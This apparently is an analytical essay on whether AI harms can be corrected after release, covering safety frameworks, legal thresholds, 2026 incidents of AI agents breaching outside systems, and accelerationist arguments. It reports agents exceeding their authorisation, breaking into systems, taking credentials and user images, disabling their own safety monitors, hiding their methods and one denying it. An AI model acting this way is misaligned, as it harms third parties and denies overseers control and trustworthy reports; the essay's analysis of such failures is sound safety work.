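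Competition between closed models creates a similar problem. Under its revised safety rules, OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one, according to another article in Fortune (2025). Holding back would achieve less once a rival's model was available, but if every company reasons this way, the least cautious one determines what the others release, and a recall by any one company accomplishes little.

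### How OpenAI decides what needs safeguards first

Companies and governments already use reversibility to decide which AI risks call for action in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's rules for the most severe ones. OpenAI normally tracks a capability closely only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible:** someone can identify how the capability would lead to severe harm.
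2. **Measurable:** tests can show how close a model is to making the harm possible.
3. **Severe:** the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. **Net new:** people couldn't already cause the same harm, on that scale or at that cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. **"Instantaneous or irremediable":** people would feel the harm immediately, or no feasible measure could remedy it.

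These criteria resemble Thierer's but are easier to meet. OpenAI requires a plausible harm, while Thierer's table requires a highly probable one. The harm can be either immediate or beyond remedy, so slowness alone wouldn't rule out a harm like the damage from CFCs. OpenAI also departs from trial and error by accepting that it may need safeguards against harms "that have never been realized".

Three capabilities met OpenAI's criteria in 2025: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. At "High", a model could make existing kinds of severe harm significantly more likely, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases the model. At "Critical", a model could create a new kind of threat, so safeguards must apply during development too. OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

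In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that a model called Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused Astra work that didn't meet its new security requirements but continued some training and testing that did. It also said it would extend its safety framework, because developing and testing such models inside the company had become riskier. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes this as a rewrite of rules that mostly date from 2023. OpenAI still used the existing thresholds when it confirmed Astra's rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

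The severity bar is so high that NotPetya's estimated $10 billion of damage falls well short of it. OpenAI says in the framework that it set the bar high so that the worst risks get enough attention, and it has other safeguards for smaller harms.

### Thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and lets the European Commission add uses to the list. When deciding whether to add one, the Commission must consider whether its results are "easily corrigible or reversible", and it can't treat damage to health, safety or fundamental rights as easy to correct or reverse.

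The EU has a separate code of practice for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. It is voluntary, but following it is one way to show compliance with the Act. Its list of features to consider when identifying systemic risks includes "high velocity", meaning that the harm could develop faster than efforts to limit it, and "difficult or impossible to reverse". Companies weigh these features, but neither is required, so a slow or repairable harm can still qualify on other grounds. This is close to the more charitable reading of Thierer's criteria.

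Since August 2026, the Commission has also had the power to ask a developer to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" after release, and to fine one that refuses. That could be very effective for a hosted model. With an open-weight model, it would stop the developer from offering new copies in Europe, but the developer couldn't delete copies people already have.

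California and New York set numerical thresholds instead. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve the model helping someone create or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally set the casualty threshold at 100, but amendments in 2026 brought it largely into line with California's.

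| Rule | Casualties | Damage | How speed or reversibility counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | The harm must be immediate or beyond remedy |
| EU code of practice | No number | No number | Both are factors to weigh |
| California and New York | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Neither counts, but the harm must come from one incident |

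OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal obligations in California and Europe, paraphrases California's threshold as more than 50 deaths. The statute also counts serious injuries, so the paraphrase could leave out an accident that injured hundreds of people but killed few.

Requiring a single incident makes the state laws easier to apply, because investigators can look for one event and one cause. It also excludes harms that build up over many small incidents. Leaded petrol did vast damage, but no single incident accounted for more than a tiny part of it. A model that gave slightly bad medical advice to 100 million people might cause thousands of deaths without meeting the laws' definition.

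The laws' reporting deadlines are also too long for the fastest harms. In California, a developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. A harm that doubled every day would grow about 33,000-fold in 15 days and eightfold in 72 hours. The reports can help officials prevent the next incident, but neither state's law gives officials the Commission's power to have a model withdrawn.

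### Ten harms on both axes

The table gives rough judgments of whether people could stop the AI system responsible for each harm and whether they could repair the damage. Each judgment assumes a typical case.

| Harm | Can someone stop the system? | Can someone repair the damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions about loans or jobs | Yes, the organisation using it can | Partly, by reconsidering cases and paying compensation |
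| A chatbot that flatters its users | Yes, within days if hosted | Mostly, but not if someone has acted on terrible advice |
| Fraud with a cloned voice | Only if the criminals use a hosted model | Often, if a bank refunds the money |
| Sexual deepfakes of a real person | Only if the maker uses a hosted model | Hardly, because copies keep circulating |
| Manipulation of an election | Partly, by closing accounts and cutting off access | Rarely, since courts seldom order a new vote |
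| A cyberattack on a power grid | Partly, since malicious programs may keep running | Equipment in days to months, deaths never |
| Help with a biological weapon | Yes if hosted, but the user keeps what he learned | No, if the weapon causes a pandemic |
| Theft of a frontier model's weights | Practically no | Only by improving defences against its use |
| Loss of control over an AI system | No, or only with great difficulty | Anything from fully to not at all |
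| Gradual loss of human influence | In principle at any time, but less easily each year | Perhaps over decades, perhaps never |

After-the-fact correction works better for the cases in the upper rows, though even there the damage can last. In the Netherlands, tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a risk-scoring algorithm much simpler than today's AI models. The government was able to stop using the algorithm and offer each family at least €30,000. But some parents had lost their homes or marriages, and more than a thousand children from affected families had been taken into care, though nobody knows how many of those removals the accusations caused.

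Fraud and deepfakes are nearly identical on the first axis but differ greatly on the second, whether the harm can be undone. British banks generally have to refund victims who were tricked into making a payment, up to £85,000, and a refund replaces what the victim lost. American websites have to remove intimate deepfakes within 48 hours of a valid request, but removal from one site doesn't delete copies on people's phones. Sunstein similarly distinguishes losses that money can make good from those it can't.

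A developer can't take back help its model has already given with a weapon, but cutting off the user may still prevent an attack. Building a biological weapon probably requires months of laboratory work, during which a novice would need help with failed experiments. A developer that hosts the model and noticed early could withdraw that help and alert the police, whereas a user with an open model could keep using it. Whether the model is hosted or open may therefore determine whether an attack happens. After the release of a contagious virus, recalling the model would make no difference.

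OpenAI defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, so a system that meets the definition cannot, by definition, be reliably recalled. The more useful questions are how likely a system is to reach that point and how people would regain control. An agent that has escaped a test environment but still depends on its developer's servers is fairly easy to stop. One that has copied its own weights to machines elsewhere is more like a released organism, because people would have to find every copy. The copies would probably be easier to find than a computer worm, since the largest models need a lot of expensive hardware, but that advantage shrinks as smaller models become more capable.

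### Whether this sorting neglects slow harms

Gradual loss of human influence is the hardest harm to classify as reversible or irreversible. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system rebelling. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of that work, this reason weakens, and people may have less power to object. Each step could look sensible and reversible. A company could at first rehire the staff it replaced, but it might not be able to once they had forgotten their skills and all its competitors had replaced their staff too.

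Delay could make such a change very expensive to undo. Suppose, as an invented example, that reversing it would cost 1 per cent of national output today and that the cost grows by 30 per cent a year. After ten years it would cost almost 14 per cent. The change might stop early or turn out to be welcome, but a harm like this could also go from repairable to practically irreversible without any single moment when somebody clearly should have acted.

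None of the thresholds is well suited to catching a gradual loss of human influence. The state laws require the harm to come from a single incident. OpenAI's framework can include a slow harm if nobody could remedy it, but the harm must also be measurable, and there is no agreed test for how much influence people have lost. The European code is more flexible because it has no fixed threshold, but a developer would still have to recognise the risk and connect it to a particular model.

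A harm that fits the criteria badly can be dropped from the tracked risks, as persuasion was. OpenAI's original 2023 framework tracked it, but the company removed it in April 2025. Fortune reported that OpenAI said it would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying in its terms of service and watch for violations after release. Nine days after the date on the new framework, OpenAI began releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o. Flattery isn't the same as political persuasion, and the old rules probably wouldn't have stopped the update. But OpenAI later admitted that it had reviewed a model's general behaviour less rigorously than the risks it formally tracked, and promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release.

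The narrower list has a good defence. Safeguards cost money and delay useful products, and staff who must treat every possible harm as an emergency will have less time for pandemics and attacks on power grids. Slow harms give people longer to respond, and courts, journalists and voters can deal with many of them. The GPT-4o episode also supports the narrower list, because the company left flattery to be fixed after release and corrected the update within a week.

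That worked because the flattery was crude enough for users to notice and complain about. A model that influenced its users more subtly might please them for years. Extra time to respond to a slow harm is useful only if someone is measuring the harm, and if everyone used similar models, there would be no unaffected group to compare them with. Doctors had the same problem when everyone had lead in their blood.

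OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation, as the European code requires. The company considers monitoring after release better suited to many of these risks than testing beforehand. That may well be right, since a model's influence depends on how people use it. But OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and sets no risk levels for manipulation, although it does for hacking, weapons and loss of control. It therefore hasn't stated at what point evidence from monitoring would lead it to withdraw a model.

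## The AI agent incidents of 2026 as a test of correction

In several incidents in 2026, including the breach of Hugging Face, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) entered other organisations' computer systems while the agents' developers were training or testing them. Nobody had asked the agents to attack outsiders. Most of the incidents have dates, so we can measure how long people took to correct them, much as researchers did for drugs.

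### From event to disclosure

The dates below come mostly from the companies' own statements. The brackets show the time since the event began.

| Incident | Event | Developer found it | Public disclosure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July (9 days) | 16 July, by the victim (5 days) | Evaluation blocked on 20 July (9 days) |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August (54 days) | Late September (about 14 weeks) | Portal taken offline on 15 September (89 days) |
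| OpenAI agent enters a New South Wales parks application | June | 29 September (3 months or more) | By 2 October | Agencies still assessing it in October |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July (3 to 4 months) | Some evaluations halted by the end of August |
| Google's Gemini model enters three companies' systems | May | By September | September (3 to 5 months) | — |
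| OpenAI agent reaches an outside chatbot | 20 September | About 15 minutes | By 25 September (5 days) | Run stopped after about 2.5 hours |

These are only some of the cases. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing. In another case, outside researchers gave the first public account. They found that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a little-used German programming wiki over about two months, using it as a message board (Fortune, 2026). About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

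All the intervals in the table are short compared with the three years that typically passed between the first report and the first withdrawal for drugs launched after 1960. But a break-in leaves records on a computer, and anyone who reads them can see that something is wrong, while a doctor treating an elderly patient's heart attack has much less evidence that a drug caused it.

### Hugging Face, May to July

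The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). By 16 July Hugging Face had removed the intruders and rebuilt the affected machines, although it didn't yet know whose agents they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform.

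Hugging Face's staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. They first tried commercial models, but safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran an open-weight model on their own machines. This is a point in favour of open weights, since the defenders could use the model without any company's approval.

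OpenAI learned of its part in the breach four days after Hugging Face's announcement. An alert on 19 July led staff to suspicious activity inside the company's network. The next day, according to OpenAI's technical report, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Because the alert came from OpenAI's own monitoring, the company might well have traced the breach even if Hugging Face had said nothing.

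Hugging Face's clean-up protected its own systems but didn't stop the source. Agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems from 13 to 19 July, so the correction delay was nine days, not five. OpenAI had shut down the family of research models mainly responsible by 23 July, but on 29 July it had to shut down another version it had since identified. A model on its developer's own servers is supposed to be the easiest kind to recall, yet OpenAI needed more than a week to find every version.

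The delay is much longer if measured from the first warning. In late May, about eight weeks before OpenAI traced the breach, an internal team noticed agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about related activity, but the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. The managers who dealt with a related failure on 5 July didn't know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. The breach began two weeks after the alert. As with rofecoxib, people noticed a problem fairly early but took much longer to decide it was serious.

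OpenAI has acknowledged that it could have responded sooner to some of these signals. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June and OpenAI's response after it traced the breach.

### The Medicare portal, June to September

On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when it got into a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The 89 days until the portal went offline divide into three parts:

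1. OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach, during a review of old agent activity that it began after the Hugging Face incident.
2. It took another 30 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.
3. The agency took five days to confirm the weakness and take the portal offline.

Documents released by the Australian government describe the last few days of the delay. The email arrived in a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and nobody saw it for almost 36 hours, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

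The 30 days are the hardest part to excuse. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, OpenAI's reporting policy puts cases that affect third parties on a slower track for security reasons. Security doesn't justify delaying a private warning to the owner, who can't fix a weakness without knowing about it, though it is a good reason to delay a public announcement that could attract other attackers before the weakness is fixed. Kwon said OpenAI would now notify those affected immediately, even if it didn't fully understand what had happened.

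The first warning also described a less serious incident than OpenAI's later account did. According to the email, OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. In a statement at the end of September, reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company said the model had retrieved internal files and credentials. Neither account says the agent reached any patient's records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

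After learning of the New South Wales breach, OpenAI notified the authorities about fifteen times faster than in the Medicare case. It learned on 29 September that an agent had entered a parks service application containing data on fires, and told the authorities on 1 October. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's explanation that new real-time monitoring had allowed OpenAI to raise the alarm within 48 hours. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent had entered the application in June, and the 48 hours began only when OpenAI learned of the breach at least three months later.

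Kwon also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have become known if OpenAI hadn't sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The record of AI incidents therefore has the same gap as the drug studies, which include only harms that somebody traced to a drug. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, which costs more than $500,000 a day. A developer with less money, or less public pressure to look, might never find its own incidents.

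### Pauses and restarts

The companies did more than repair individual weaknesses. OpenAI twice stopped some of its most important work:

- 18 August: OpenAI announces that it has paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stays on hold.
- 28 August: The largest run restarts.
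- 20 September: An agent in a training run reaches an outside chatbot. OpenAI stops the run and then pauses training and other work with its most capable models more widely.
- 28 September: Reuters relays a report that OpenAI has shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal safety tests.
- 1 October: OpenAI resumes training, eleven days after the second pause began.

Anthropic also halted its external hacking evaluations and some of its riskier training, and later resumed part of the work. After the Hugging Face breach, it reviewed hundreds of millions of its own records and told the Australian inquiry that it had found no similar breaches of government sites there.

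These measures were a burden for companies in close competition. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitored. The second pause also benefited others. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in a widely used data compression tool, and the tool's maintainers released corrected versions.

The September incident shows that the first pause had sped up detection but left other weaknesses in place. Discovery had taken 54 days in the Medicare case. In September, monitoring raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a reviewer began looking at it three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. But staff then let the run continue for more than two hours. OpenAI also found other cases in which agents had reached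 outside services by a similar route, and its monitoring had sometimes underrated their severity.

On 3 and 6 October, after the second restart, agents coding inside OpenAI disabled or weakened systems meant to monitor them, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI said nobody outside the company was affected. METR and Redwood separately reported weaknesses that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this.

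### What kept the harm small

Advocates of after-the-fact correction can reasonably cite this record in their favour. There are no known deaths, and the organisations could repair most of the known damage. OpenAI told Australia about a breach that nobody there had noticed, and it gave up weeks of training to improve its safeguards. Wildavsky would have expected people to learn from errors like these, and they probably learned more about containing agents from the summer's incidents than they would have from another year of forecasts.

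Correction only partly explains the good outcome, however. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach 54 days after it happened. The harm was small because the portal held statistics rather than patients' records, and because the agent was looking for an answer to a research question. If the agent had deleted the files or published sensitive ones, OpenAI would have found out too late to prevent the damage.

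Correction did more at Hugging Face, where staff removed the intruding agents and replaced stolen credentials. But the agents' narrow aim also limited the damage. OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on solving a hacking test, and they broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. They still depended on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the evaluation.

Some of the harm may still be permanent. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, citing the BBC, reports that OpenAI found at least 53 cases in which an agent had taken an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and moved it elsewhere. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data, but the company accepted that this didn't justify what the agents did. OpenAI was trying to get the images removed, but it can't be sure that nobody has saved a copy.

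OpenAI reportedly shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. This is evidence for precaution before release rather than correction afterwards, although OpenAI acted voluntarily and had presumably learned from the earlier incidents what to test for.

### From survivable incidents to unsurvivable ones

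A hundred incidents without a catastrophe do not by themselves rule out a very high risk of one in the next hundred. Suppose the 100 or so organisations that OpenAI contacted represent 100 independent incidents. The rule of three, which drug researchers use for side effects that nobody has yet seen, then gives an upper limit of about 3 per cent for the chance that any one incident is catastrophic. The true figure is probably far lower, but at 3 per cent the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next hundred incidents would be about 95 per cent.

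Even that limit applies only if future incidents resemble past ones. The incidents are not really independent, since many involved the same models and weaknesses. Later models will also be more capable. If an agent can't disable a power grid, the fact that it hasn't done so is no evidence of what a more capable agent would do.

The measured delays are more informative, because we can calculate how much a harm would grow during them. OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face breach. A harm that doubled daily would have grown 512-fold in that time. The September response was far better, at two and a half hours. A worm that doubled every 37 minutes, as Code Red did, would have grown about 17-fold before anyone stopped it, which might be tolerable if it started small. A worm as fast as Slammer, which infected more than 90 per cent of its targets in ten minutes, would have infected most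 of its targets before the first alert.

These comparisons with drugs and faulty car parts assume that the agents aren't trying to avoid correction. But some of OpenAI's agents tried to conceal how they had obtained their answers, and one of the October agents denied having removed its monitor. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know whether its models have a general tendency to evade monitoring. If they do, the cases that people detect quickly may be the less capable attempts, which would make the average delay in the record too low.

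After the failure in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July. The repair lasted about a day before agents were back on the internet. The August pause led to better monitoring, but the September incident then exposed slow decisions and gaps in the alerts. Such a sequence is acceptable when each failure leaves people able to make the next repair, but in an unsurvivable accident only the safeguards already in place would matter.

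## How accelerationists answer the irreversibility objection

Accelerationism is the view that technology, especially AI, should progress as fast as possible. Critics use the word loosely for anyone who opposes controls on AI, but these people have different reasons. Some think AI won't cause a catastrophe. Others think it might, but expect restraint to fail or to do more damage. Their differences become clearer when we ask what happens if the first serious error can't be corrected.

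Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think humanity would not survive such an error. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers can test a method for controlling AI only on systems too weak to overpower humanity. The method then has to work on the first system that is strong enough, because nobody would be left to try again if it failed. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on Earth but can't reach after launch. They want an international treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

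A common reply is that capability may rise gradually, with each new system only slightly stronger than ones people have already tested. A weak system that tried to take over would probably fail and give a warning, so the first error would be less likely to be fatal. But developers would still eventually build a system that could succeed, and a system that recognised their tests might behave well until it could. Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that such a system would be hostile, which many AI researchers doubt. Accelerationists still need an answer, though, even if the chance of hostility is modest.

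### Andreessen and the denial of catastrophe

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". Its list of enemies includes the precautionary principle, existential risk and risk management, according to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). The manifesto also calls it "a form of murder" when people die because others slowed down AI that could have saved them.

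The manifesto barely discusses errors that people can't correct. It comes closest when it claims that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology created. Leaded petrol is a counterexample, since no treatment restored the intelligence that exposed children had lost. Andreessen also relies on markets to discipline sellers, who learn or go out of business when buyers stay away. This works for products that people buy repeatedly and whose faults they notice. It can't correct a disaster that kills the buyers, and it does little for victims who never bought the product.

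Andreessen can ignore these limits only because he thinks AI won't cause such a disaster. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. He argued that AI is computer code that people build and control, so it has no goals of its own. He also asked what evidence could prove the fear wrong.

It is fair to ask for testable claims, and researchers can now test some, such as whether a model evades monitoring or ignores limits on its actions. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did both, although nobody had told them to attack it. They didn't need to be alive or to want anything in the human sense to do this. The breach is weak evidence that AI will kill everyone, but it counts against the claim that software can't pursue ends its makers didn't choose.

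The accusation of murder doesn't settle anything either. Fortune (2023) asked about the lives that AI could end. If a person who delays AI is responsible for everyone it would have saved, a person who releases it must be responsible for everyone it kills, and the comparison then depends on probabilities, which the manifesto doesn't give. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, objected to its certainty and its lack of respect for data in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*

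### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022. One of its founders was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who started the computer hardware company Extropic and wrote under the name Beff Jezos until Forbes identified him in December 2023. The movement's early texts borrow from thermodynamics, claiming that life and civilisation tend towards forms that capture and use more energy, and that AI continues this process.

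Verdon's answer to the problem of error resembles Wildavsky's. He argues that nobody can predict which designs will turn out badly, so society should allow many to compete and let the failures disappear. He expects customers to reject unreliable AI, which would push companies to make it controllable. He also fears that central control would stop this experimentation and give a few institutions too much power.

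Competition can correct errors only if some competitors survive them, a limit that Wildavsky accepted for his own theory. Verdon would need to show that AI errors will not affect all competitors at once, which is doubtful when many companies use similar models and all their systems share one internet. Selection also favours whatever spreads best, which may not be what people want.

Another difficulty is that e/acc's founding principles give biological life no special status. If machines replaced people and used energy more effectively, that wouldn't clearly be an error under the theory. Many supporters would surely consider it one, but they would need a reason from outside the theory. A tendency in physics doesn't determine what people should value, and it doesn't make restraint impossible, as the treaty on CFCs showed.

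### Howard's case that control is irreversible

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, is much less confident that AI is safe. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) focuses on what happens if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. In effect, he applies the precautionary principle to regulation, whose effects "may turn out to be impossible to undo".

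Howard starts from the fact that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can't be made safe for every use. A regulator that insists on safety therefore has to limit people to a restricted service instead of the full model. The companies that own the models keep full access, which lets them build better models faster than anyone else. Governments, rich firms and criminals then try to buy, steal or train their own, while ordinary people are left without the means to defend themselves. Enforcing the restrictions would eventually require surveillance of personal computers. Howard thinks that societies have historically undone such differences in power only through violence, and that even violence might fail against rulers with advanced AI.

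This answer is serious because a permanent dictatorship would also be an irreversible catastrophe. But Howard describes forces that concentrate power even without licensing, such as Google's advantage in data and the use of AI to improve AI, so leaving developers alone might produce the same result. Openness also has a permanent drawback, since nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. Legislators can give a licensing law an expiry date in case it turns out to be bad, although this helps only if the companies it favoured haven't become strong enough to keep it in force.

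Howard's argument also depends on having time to learn. He cites a forecast that puts the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1 per cent. No one could have refuted the forecast this far ahead of 2043, but it is a poor basis for waiting now. According to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

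The 2026 incidents are harder for Howard to explain. He says developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it, and he wants governments to regulate uses rather than development. But OpenAI's agents entered other organisations' systems while the company was still training and testing them. Howard could reasonably reply that running an agent with internet access counts as use. Regulating uses would then mean inspecting what developers do before release, which is close to what he opposed.

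### Iterative deployment

Iterative deployment means releasing increasingly capable systems one at a time so that people can find faults and adapt before the next one. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI said it wanted to learn from less powerful versions to minimise situations with only "one shot to get it right". Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a former OpenAI board member, defends the same approach in *Superagency* (2025), written with Greg Beato. He argues that frequent releases make products safer because many users expose faults that developers would miss.

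So their answer is to keep the first serious error small. This takes the objection more seriously than Andreessen does. The method also suited problems like the flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days. But the company learns only about dangers that appear in a release, and the method works only if the next system isn't much more dangerous than the last.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives a reason to doubt that the steps will stay small. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did little damage, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of more capable but no better behaved agents could take control of computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He runs a competing company, and his prediction may be too pessimistic. If he is right, though, only one or two generations of models might separate a lesson learned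 with little damage from a disaster.

Releases can also shorten the time available for learning. ChatGPT's success after November 2022 led rivals to hurry out their own products, so the feedback OpenAI gained came with more competitive pressure. OpenAI said in 2023 that if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted, it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment. Its pauses in 2026 and its reported decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fit that caveat. But much of the danger that year came from systems the company hadn't yet released, and releasing in steps doesn't contain those.

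### Building defences and a brake

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, agrees with accelerationists that delay does harm, but thinks it matters which technologies people accelerate. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc. This means prioritising technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software. He prefers defences that don't rely on a central authority, partly because he shares Howard's fear of concentrated power. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction at about 10 per cent.

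In January 2025 he considered what to do if defences weren't ready in time. His first choice was to make the users, deployers and developers of AI liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he would support creating a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need new digital signatures from three international bodies every week to keep working. The signatures would authorise either all the chips or none, so the signatories couldn't switch off only their rivals' machines.

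Of the answers considered so far, only this one would let people stop a bad situation from growing worldwide. It also keeps options open, since governments could install the controls without deciding to use them. But manufacturers would have to build the controls into chips years before anyone needed them, and existing chips would lack them. A slowdown would also be useless once a dangerous system had learned to run on the remaining machines. Liability, his first choice, is subject to the judgment-proof problem.

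Defences may not keep up either. A new virus can spread before factories can make a vaccine, and Yudkowsky and Soares would not expect any human defence to hold against superintelligence. Buterin's plan is most convincing for misuse and for AI that is dangerous but still beatable, where protection helps whether or not anyone slows AI down.

### Slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who aren't accelerationists, accept in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but they expect this to take decades. They separate three processes: researchers improve AI methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people reorganise their work around those products. The last is slow even when research is fast. Factories needed about forty years to gain much from electric power because owners had to redesign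 the buildings and the work done in them.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, society will usually have time to correct mistakes, because organisations will hold back AI from decisions where errors have serious consequences. They therefore prefer resilience to non-proliferation, a policy of keeping powerful models in a few hands. They doubt that governments could enforce it for long, and think relying on a few companies would create single points of failure. They recommend measures that would help in many possible futures, such as better software security, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

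Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in 2025 that AI spreads much faster than earlier technologies and that AI research itself may be the use that matters most. AI developers can adopt their own models at once, without persuading a hospital or redesigning a factory. Some evidence supports this, though it is disputed. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Sceptics pointed to the data missing from the public version and to the company's rapidly growing spending on computing power.

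Slow diffusion is a good reason to expect that there will be time to correct AI's effects on jobs, schools or medicine. It offers less protection against an agent that escapes during testing, because the agent can reach anything connected to the internet before customers adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience measures would still help in that case, so their policy advice is useful even if their forecast is wrong.

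### The argument over pace in autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies slow the improvement of their models. His reasons were the Hugging Face breach and the growing use of AI to build better AI, called recursive self-improvement. He wanted outside evaluators inside every leading company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an agreement with authoritarian governments.

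Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. By 2026 the models were worth studying, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This fits the economists' case for waiting. He is somewhere between the camps, since he still wants to build the technology that Yudkowsky and Soares would ban.

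Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, but they didn't all agree to the same thing. Altman said pacing didn't mean stopping. Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back releases would not have prevented the breach of Hugging Face.

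Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued that users won't want agents that disobey them and that companies are liable for harm, so each company has good reason to slow down when safety requires it. For example, Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months without asking anyone else to wait (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He also supported independent evaluators and urged companies to spend most of their computing power on products rather than on recursive self-improvement.

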